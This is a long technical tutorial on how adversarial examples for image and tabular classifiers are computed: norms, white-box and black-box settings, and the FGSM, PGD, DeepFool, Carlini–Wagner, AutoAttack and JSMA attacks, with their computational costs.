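# How adversarial examples are computed with and without access to the model, and what they cost on images and on tabular data

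## What an adversarial example is and how the cost of finding one is counted

A classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a scanned digit or the columns of a loan application, and returns a class, such as "7" or "will repay". Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples and do well on new inputs of the same kind. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it is close to one the model classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for changes to digits and photographs too small for a person to notice, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Research on deliberately evading classifiers is older, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues trace it back to 2004 in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*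 (2019).

Random noise seldom has the same effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that run from 0 to 1. A person could hardly read the result, but the classifier still got 51% right. Their computed changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 and reduced its accuracy to zero. So an attacker has to search for the change, and the computation this takes depends on what the attacker can see of the model and perhaps on the data too. Many researchers hold that searching without seeing inside the model takes a lot of computation on images, which have hundreds of thousands of inputs, but a manageable amount on tables, which have tens or hundreds.

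### The definition

A model f takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns a class f(x). The input dimension is d, and the true class of x is y. An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ for which f(x′) ≠ y and the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

Papers differ on whether the model must classify the original x correctly, and the choice affects the results. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who may aim for any wrong class succeeds on 20% of inputs without changing them. Papers usually report an attack's success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that become misclassified, and the model's robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The two add up to 100% only if the model classified every attacked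 input correctly before the attack, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) note in their review of 53 papers, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*.

The definition also assumes that a small change leaves the true class the same, which is nearly always safe for photographs but less so for tables. If an attacker changes "employed" to "unemployed", only one column differs, but a loan model that now rejects the applicant may be right. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, therefore requires an error against the true label of the changed input. For any image of a 3, there is a nearest image that a perfect classifier labels 9, but that image really does show a 9, so it is not an adversarial example. Attack software rarely has the true label of x′, so it checks whether the predicted class has changed.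 Published success rates on tables may therefore include some rows where the new prediction is correct.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular class chosen beforehand, which is usually harder. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 target classes to save computation. When there are only two classes, as in most fraud or loan data, the two attacks are the same.

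### Norms, on a model small enough to work by hand

Take a model with four inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.2x₄ − 0.5

A positive score means class 1 and anything else means class 0. At the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.35, so the model returns class 1. To get class 0, an attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.35. Lowering x₁, x₃ or x₄, which have positive weights, reduces the score, as does raising x₂, which has a negative weight.

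The size of the change required depends on the norm used to measure it. Three norms are in common use, and each has a different best attack on the toy model.

| Norm | What it measures | Smallest change that gives class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many inputs change | 1 input: x₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.325 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.152: δ = (−0.132, 0.066, −0.033, −0.013) |
| L∞ | largest change to any one input | 0.095: every input moves by 0.095 |

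These answers come from short formulas that work because the model is linear. The smallest L2 change is the straight-line distance to the boundary between the classes, which equals the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or 0.35 / 2.3. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DeepFool that uses the same geometry. The smallest L∞ change is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.35 / 3.7.

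When Carlini and Wagner measure L0 on colour images, they count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, so a budget of 10 pixels can mean 30 changed inputs. They say that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly. Researchers still use the norms because they are easy to compute and because results under the same norm can be compared across papers.

### Two optimisation problems

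Nearly every attack solves one of two problems, at least approximately. One looks for the smallest change that flips the class:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The other fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss within it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right class. In both problems, x + δ must also stay in the valid range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), which compares 102 attack implementations, calls the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget.

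For the toy model and the L∞ norm, the answer to the smallest-change problem is 0.095. The answer to the largest-loss problem depends on the budget. The loss for class 1 rises as the score falls, so the worst point within the budget has the score 0.35 − 3.7ε. At ε = 0.05 the score is 0.165 and the model still returns class 1. At ε = 0.1 it is −0.02 and the attack succeeds. A smallest-change attack yields a distance for each input, which papers summarise as a mean or a median, while a largest-loss attack yields a yes or no, which they summarise as a success rate at the chosen ε. These results can't be compared directly. To put them on one scale, Cinà and colleagues used a line search to find the smallest ε at which the largest-loss attacks work on each input. Each extra budget tried requires more evaluations of the model.

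The largest-loss problem is also used in defence. In *adversarial training*, the developer trains a model on adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the attack as a maximisation inside the minimisation of training. The developer therefore has to compute attacks throughout training, which makes an attack that needs little computation valuable.

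Neural networks have no formula for the smallest adversarial change like the one for the toy model, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing it exactly is usually infeasible. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the smallest change that makes the model predict a target class, but they solved an easier version. Instead of strictly requiring the target class, it minimises a weighted sum of the size of δ and a loss that falls as the model gives that class more probability. A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak or stopped too early.

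### What the attacker can see

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker reads the model's parameters and computes the gradient, which is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. On the toy model, a white-box attacker has the weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0.2) and so knows which way to push each input and which input matters most. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Suppose the attacker lowers x₁ from 0.5 to 0.4. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the score drop from 0.35 to 0.15 and learns that the direction is good. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees "class 1" both times and learns only that the boundary is further away.

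A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, for instance its architecture but not its weights. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a "no-box" setting, in which the attacker cannot send the target any inputs. The attacker must then compute adversarial examples on a substitute model they own and hope that these also fool the target. An attacker with query access can also train the substitute on the target's outputs.

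Carlini and colleagues say defenders should assume the white-box case, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse. This is sound in principle, but it assumes that the white-box attack used to test the model was effective. Some defences distort the gradients, so attacks that follow them fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues mention a case in which an attacker obtained usable gradients against such a defence through queries alone.

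The balance between white-box and black-box research differs between images and tables. Freiesleben observed in 2020 that work on adversarial examples tended towards the white-box setting, although real attackers more often lack access to the model's internals. Of the 61 attacks on tables that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected, 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box.

### Units of cost

A forward pass runs the model once, from input to output. A backward pass then works from the output back to the input and computes the gradient, which contains the derivatives for all d inputs. It takes about as much computation as a forward pass, within a small factor, whether d is 4 or 268,203. Only a white-box attacker can run a backward pass on the target model.

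A *query* is one evaluation of the attacked model on one input. For a black-box attacker, each query is one forward pass, and a batch of 100 inputs counts as 100 queries even if a graphics processor (GPU) handles them together. Cinà and colleagues also count backward passes as queries, so their limit of 2,000 per input allows 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack, which uses one forward and one backward pass per step. Other attacks use the two kinds of pass in different proportions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one attack that changes few input values used 388 forward passes and only 18 backward ones. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations of a well-known attack that ran two backward passes where one was enough.

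Wall-clock time is the measure that ultimately matters to the attacker, but it is the hardest to compare across setups. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Cinà and colleagues, two closely related versions of an iterative gradient attack, from different software libraries, used almost the same number of passes (about 1,000 forward and 990 backward). One took 282 seconds and the other 692 on the same type of GPU. Time also depends on the size of the model. Chen and colleagues put one evaluation of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, at tens of milliseconds on a single GPU. At 20 milliseconds each, 100,000 queries sent one after another take a little over half an hour. The small networks common for tabular data need far less arithmetic per query, so the same number of queries can take much longer on an image than on a table row. If the model is behind a web service, network delay and request limits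 may matter more than the arithmetic.

These units mean little without the success rate. An attack that gives up early on difficult inputs has a low average, and many papers average queries over successful attacks only. A high value in any of these units also doesn't show that a model is safe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which breaks seven published defences, gives the example of two equally robust models where an adversarial example takes one second to compute on one and ten seconds on the other.

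Papers report the efficiency of attacks inconsistently, especially on tabular data. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only 18 deal with efficiency and 24 never mention it. Those that measure it mostly give run time, a few give the number of queries, and there is no standard. Work on language models now separates the limits on an attack more carefully. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists query budget, computing resources and attack time as constraints that an evaluator should state.

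### Images and tables as inputs

A grey image of h × w pixels is a vector of hw numbers, and a colour image is a vector of 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The vector therefore grows quickly with the image's height and width, while a row of a table usually has few entries.

| Data | What the model takes in | Input dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 grey pixels | 784 |
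| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 colour pixels | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photograph, as Inception-v3 takes it | 299 × 299 colour pixels | 268,203 |
| Wine quality | 11 laboratory measurements | 11 |
| Phishing URLs | 63 properties of a web address | 63 |
| Adult (census records) | 6 numeric and 8 categorical columns | 105 |

The large photograph has about 2,500 times as many inputs as the encoded census record. The inputs also differ in kind, because every value in an image is a brightness on the same scale and can always be raised or lowered slightly. A budget such as ε = 8/255, common in image work, allows the same change in brightness for each of the 268,203 values.

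The columns of a table have different units, and some have none. He and colleagues follow the usual practice of rescaling each numeric column so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1. This gives a single ε some meaning across columns, although a change of 0.01 may be a few months of age in one column and a thousand dollars in another. For categories they use *one-hot encoding*, in which a column with five possible values becomes five inputs, one set to 1 and the others to 0. In the Adult data this turns 8 categorical columns into 99 inputs, which together with the 6 numeric columns gives the model 105 inputs.

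An attacker who swaps whole categories in the Adult data has 14 columns to choose from, while one who follows gradients works with 105 numeric inputs. Changing a person from "married" to "divorced" sets one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a change of 2 in L0, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L∞. An L∞ budget below 1 rules out any such swap. A gradient attack at ε = 0.3 can still produce a row that is 0.7 married and 0.3 divorced. The model will return a class for that row, but no real record could contain those values. An attack on a table therefore has to respect feature constraints, the rules that a valid row must obey.

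## Gradient attacks on image classifiers: FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner

In the toy model, an attacker can tell from the weights alone which way to push each input. In a neural network, the direction also depends on the image, because the effect of each pixel on the score depends on the other pixels. A white-box attacker therefore computes the gradient at the current image, changes the image slightly, and often computes the gradient again. The attacks below differ mainly in how many times they compute the gradient and which loss they use.

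### Why two passes give every derivative

In the forward pass, a small example network with one hidden layer multiplies its d inputs by a weight matrix W, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix V. This gives one raw score per class, the *logit*, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

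The backward pass applies the chain rule in the opposite order, starting from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Multiplying these by the transpose of V gives the derivatives for the hidden units. The derivatives for units that were zero in the forward pass are then set to zero, and multiplying the result by the transpose of W gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the d inputs.

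The forward and backward passes each use every weight once, so they take about the same time. A bigger image makes both passes slower but doesn't add more of them. An attacker who can't see the weights could instead change one input value at a time and watch the output, but that takes at least one extra query per value. That is 4 extra queries for the toy model and 268,203 for a photograph in Inception-v3.

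### L-BFGS: accurate but slow

Szegedy and colleagues computed their adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates how a function curves from the gradients of recent steps. For a target class t, the weighted sum it minimises is

c‖δ‖ + L(f(x + δ), t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. The constant c sets how much keeping the change small matters compared with reaching class t. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its class, and if it is too small, the change is bigger than necessary. Nobody knows the right value beforehand, so the attack solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the closest image that the model puts in class t.

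L-BFGS produces adversarial images very close to the originals. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. But the method is too slow for adversarial training. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on a laptop, L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds for one MNIST digit and more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a larger network.

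### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1, so each input value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one addition.

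On the toy model, FGSM lowers x₁, x₃ and x₄ and raises x₂. With ε = 0.1, the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and its score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.08 − 0.5 = −0.02, so the class flips. The score falls by 0.37, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2). No change of at most ε per feature lowers a linear model's score further, so FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

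The sum of absolute weights has one term per input, so with d inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε · m · d. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one. The toy model has m = 0.925. With the same m and 784 inputs, a model's score would shift by about 0.73 at ε = 0.001, about twice the 0.35 needed to flip the toy model's class.

Random noise shifts the score less than FGSM because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically shifts by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. When the weights are of similar size, this shift grows with √d, while the FGSM shift grows with d, so FGSM moves the score about √d times as far. This ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit and 518 for a photograph in Inception-v3.

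This assumes that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. A model that averages its d pixels has weights of 1/d, so the shift is ε however large the image is. A high input dimension helps the attacker only if the sum of the weights' absolute values grows with it.

#### Are neural networks really that linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear models, because designers build them from nearly linear components to make training easier. FGSM causes many errors in undefended networks, which fits this argument. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

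*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity assumption behind FGSM. A network whose units are either zero or linear is exactly linear within small regions of the input space. If the assumption is taken literally, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

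Carlini and Wagner got a result that seems to conflict with this. When they moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a line made of many short segments with similar slopes is still nearly straight. FGSM can work across several linear regions, but it needs most derivatives to keep their sign over a distance of ε, and on a large network with a hard goal they often don't.

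### PGD: many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and a fresh gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Π denotes projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, projection clips each input to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. On the toy model with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, starting from x itself, x₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.46, then 0.42, then 0.38, which the projection moves back to 0.4. After three steps, PGD reaches the point that FGSM found in one. The extra steps don't help on a linear model, but on a network they let PGD follow the gradient as it changes from point to point.

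PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, which helps it avoid getting stuck near the original image. The attacker can also run it from several random points and keep the best result. Without the random start, the attack is called the basic iterative method (BIM).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows that extra steps strengthen the attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 87.3% of normal images correctly. At a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by 10 percentage points. Later steps lower accuracy less. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, going from 40 steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts took 50 times as much computation and lowered accuracy from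 93.2% to 89.3%.

The same experiments included 100,000 random starts on each of several images. PGD ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, and no start reached a much higher loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They may be right, but an individual PGD run can still fall well short of the best gradient attack, as the problems with masked gradients below show.

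### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

PGD works within a fixed budget. DeepFool looks for the smallest change, measured in L2. For a linear model with score s(x) and weights w, the nearest point on the class boundary is at

δ = −(s(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

On the toy model this is −(0.35 / 5.29) · (2, −1, 0.5, 0.2), the L2 solution in the earlier table, and DeepFool finds it in one step. On a network, it uses the gradient at the current point in place of w, takes the step, and repeats until the class changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image is past the boundary. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary for each of the other classes and steps towards the nearest. This needs a gradient for each class it compares, so one step can take several backward passes.

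Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, compared with 80 for FGSM, but its changes were about 25 times smaller in L2. The comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount, and which they ran with one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes were about the same size as those of L-BFGS, but it took 1.1 seconds instead of more than 50.

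DeepFool is greedy, so it may not find the smallest change. On Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 change of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack.

### Carlini–Wagner: thousands of steps

The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack returns to the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues, but replaces the cross-entropy loss. Its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ)

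where Zᵢ is the logit of class i and t is the target class. This *margin loss* is the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit. With κ = 0, it reaches zero as soon as the target class wins, and after that only the size of the change matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the model is confident in the wrong class. Attackers can also use the margin loss without gradients, by estimating its slope from queries.

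Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions and found that the best gave changes about three times smaller than the worst, which was cross-entropy. They attribute this to cross-entropy being almost flat when a model is confident. Its average gradient was about one millionth at the original images and about one half at the nearest adversarial examples. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore about a million times too large near the end, and the attack overshoots. Logits change much more evenly between the original image and the adversarial example.

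The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimise over w, which can take any value. This choice mattered less than the choice of loss function, and with the best loss, clipping the pixels instead gave changes of about the same size.

In the toy model, if the score s is the logit of class 1 and class 0 has a logit of zero, the margin is max(s, 0). At c = 0.1, the best δ lowers the score only to 0.086, so the model still returns class 1. The class first changes at c = 0.132, where the perturbation is 0.152, the same as DeepFool's. A larger c gives the same answer on the linear model but tends to make the perturbation larger on a network, so the attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that changes the class.

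This is expensive. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c and took 10,000 gradient steps for each. The number of passes per image follows directly from such settings:

| Attack | Forward and backward passes per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 random starts | 4,000 |
| C&W, 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c | 400,000 |

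Most of the steps in the C&W attack add little, since 1,000 steps came within 5% of the best result in 92% of cases. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks are 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, but that no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

Whether the extra steps are worth it depends on the goal. On Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest L∞ change with each of three attacks:

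| Attack | Any wrong class: success and average change | Randomly chosen class: success and average change |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 |
| FGSM in many small steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 |
| C&W | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 |

A change of 0.004 is one brightness level. If any wrong class will do, one step works as well as thousands against this undefended network. To reach a chosen class, an attacker needs more than one step, but not necessarily the full C&W search. On CIFAR-10, repeated small steps found slightly smaller untargeted L∞ changes than C&W in about a tenth of the time.

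### When masked gradients make a model look robust

All of these attacks depend on a usable gradient, and *gradient masking* is anything in a model that hides it. Multiplying the toy model's score by 100, for example, raises it from 0.35 to 35 at the starting point. This doesn't change the class the model assigns to any input, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of class 1 is now so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged.

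Defensive distillation worked largely in this way. It trained a network with the logits divided by a constant such as 100, used that network's output probabilities to train a second one in the same way, and removed the division at test time. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the average size of the logits had risen from 5.8 to 482 and that most gradients were zero. Their own attack, which uses the logits directly and skips the softmax, succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the L2 changes it needed were only about a quarter larger than on an undistilled network. Dividing the logits by 100 again should have restored FGSM, but FGSM still failed, for reasons that remained unexplained.

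Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list other ways a gradient can be useless. A defence may include an operation that has no derivative, such as rounding, or add randomness, which makes each gradient point in a slightly different direction. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and can average the gradient over many random draws. Averaging over 30 draws takes 30 times as much computation per step, which is still practical. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* breaks seven of nine defences from one leading conference in 2018, and all seven relied on such effects.

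*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* mentions a defence that its developers had tested only with FGSM, reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on pixels from 0 to 1. No classifier can be that accurate, because with any budget above 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey.

Passing a checklist for gradient masking does not prove much, though. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They argue that five common warning signs of masking, which many researchers had come to treat as a complete test, do not cover every case.

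### AutoAttack: a standard test

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame many false claims of robustness on ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. They showed the effect of the loss on a published CIFAR-10 defence where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, made the same attack far more effective.

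APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The user sets only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein also propose a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign flipped. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while the C&W margin would go from −2 to −200. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not work on most fraud or loan data, which have only two.

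Croce and Hein compared the methods on 43 models. The best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. APGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%, and APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. Most of the improvement came from changing the loss. The C&W margin loss did nearly as well on average, at 49.46%, but on some models it was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR.

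AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed configuration:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of 9 target classes.
- FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein that looks for the smallest change, also for 100 steps against each of 9 classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack, with 5,000 queries. It uses no gradient, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

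*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that each FAB step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. An image that resists all four attacks therefore requires about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes. At 20 milliseconds each, running them one after another takes a little over three minutes. The one attack that doesn't use gradients accounts for more than half of the passes.

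Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the attack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Some of those papers had tried to follow published advice on testing. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that defence.

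### How the attacks compare under one limit

Under their limit of 2,000 passes per image, Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result of any attack, across all budgets. A score of 100 means that it always matched the smallest change found. These are some of the L∞ results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Score | Forward + backward passes | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.9 | 40 + 20 | 7.9 s |
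| DeepFool | 46.8 | 129 + 128 | 64 s |
| C&W | 62.5 | 1,321 + 640 | 2,314 s |
| BIM | 94.6 | 999 + 989 | 692 s |
| APGD | 97.5 | 775 + 755 | 712 s |

FGSM uses more than two passes here because of the line search over ε. The figures for FGSM, DeepFool and C&W come from each attack's weakest implementation. The limit also puts C&W at a disadvantage, because most software runs it for 10,000 steps per value of c and Cinà and colleagues had to cut this to fit. For an attacker limited to about 1,000 steps, the iterative sign attacks are the better choice. On ImageNet, where an image has many times more inputs, APGD and BIM scored 97 and 98 under the same limit, so they did not need more steps for the larger images.

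An attack's score also depends heavily on its implementation. On ImageNet, the original code for APGD scored 39.1 for L∞ and another library's version scored 97. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy by default and the other version used the DLR loss. In a third library, APGD restarted from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Its score for one norm on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.9 to about 26. No attack scored 100 in any of the tests, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine several attacks when measuring a model's robustness.

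## The Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes few inputs

FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel by a small amount. An attacker can instead change a few inputs by a large amount, which keeps the L0 norm of the perturbation small. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the first attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which is white-box and targeted.

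### From the loss gradient to the Jacobian

A loss gradient has one number per input, and that number mixes the effects on all the classes. For cross-entropy with target class t, the derivative for input i is

∂ log Fₜ / ∂xᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − (sum over all classes k of Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ)

where Fₖ is the probability of class k and Zₖ its logit. The Jacobian keeps the classes apart. It is a matrix with one row per class and one column per input, and each entry is the derivative of one class's logit with respect to one input. For an MNIST classifier it has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. An attacker can use it to find a pixel that raises the target class without also raising a third class.

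JSMA reduces each column to two numbers. The first, αᵢ, is the derivative of the target's logit with respect to input i. The second, βᵢ, is the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits. The *saliency map* gives each input a score:

Sᵢ = αᵢ · |βᵢ| if αᵢ ≥ 0 and βᵢ ≤ 0, and otherwise Sᵢ = 0

An input with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6, but one with α = 3 and β = 1 scores zero because raising it also increases the total output for the other classes. The attack uses a second map, with the sign conditions reversed, to choose which inputs to lower.

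Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives of the logits because the softmax makes the derivatives of the probabilities extreme. Using probabilities would also make β redundant. The probabilities always add up to 1, so β would equal −α and the score would be α².

The toy model has two classes, so its Jacobian has two rows. Suppose class 1 has the logit s/2 and class 0 the logit −s/2. The row for class 0 is then (−1, 0.5, −0.25, −0.1), and the row for class 1 is the same with the signs flipped. To reach class 0, the attacker can lower x₁, x₃ or x₄, which have scores of 1, 0.0625 and 0.01, or raise x₂, which has a score of 0.25. The attack picks x₁, which has the highest score. Lowering it by 0.18, from 0.5 to 0.32, reduces s from 0.35 to −0.01, so changing one input flips the class.

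These scores depend on how the logits are written. If class 1 had the logit s and class 0 a fixed logit of zero, the model would give each input the same probabilities as before, but α would be zero everywhere, and so would every score.

### The algorithm

For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues run the attack as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. For every pair of pixels still available, add up the two α values and the two β values, and score the pair with the product of the sums.
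3. Set both pixels of the best pair to 1, the brightest value, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now returns the target class, if the attack has used up its pixel budget, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The attack never undoes a change, and its budget limits the share of pixels it can change. In a 784-pixel image, a limit of 14.5% allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels.

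The attack scores pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each scores zero alone, but the pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9 and scores about 26.6. Larger groups would offer more options, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

### The MNIST experiment

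Papernot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that classified 99.4% of test digits correctly. They took 10,000 digits from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to get each digit classified as each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attacks. With the 14.5% budget, 97.1% succeeded. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second on a machine with a GPU. A higher budget hardly raised the success rate. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

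A pixel that goes from black to white is easy to see, so the changes are visible as specks. Papernot and colleagues therefore asked people on an online work platform to read the digits. The participants correctly read 95.3% of untouched digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more pixels changed. A person may therefore misread a few of the successful attacks too, although the average attack changed far fewer pixels than the limit.

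### What it costs

An average successful attack on MNIST takes 16 steps. Each step needs one forward pass and one backward pass per class to compute the Jacobian, so the whole attack needs about 176 passes. That is more than the 40 passes of a 20-step PGD attack but far fewer than a full C&W search. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a single step would take 1,001 passes. An efficient implementation can use just two backward passes per step, however many classes there are, because the score uses only the sum of the other classes' derivatives, and one backward pass gives the gradient of a sum.

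The pair search is harder to avoid. It needs no further passes through the model, but the attack scores every available pair of inputs at each step, and d inputs form d(d − 1)/2 pairs.

| Data | Input dimension d | Pairs in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 11 | 55 |
| Adult | 105 | 5,460 |
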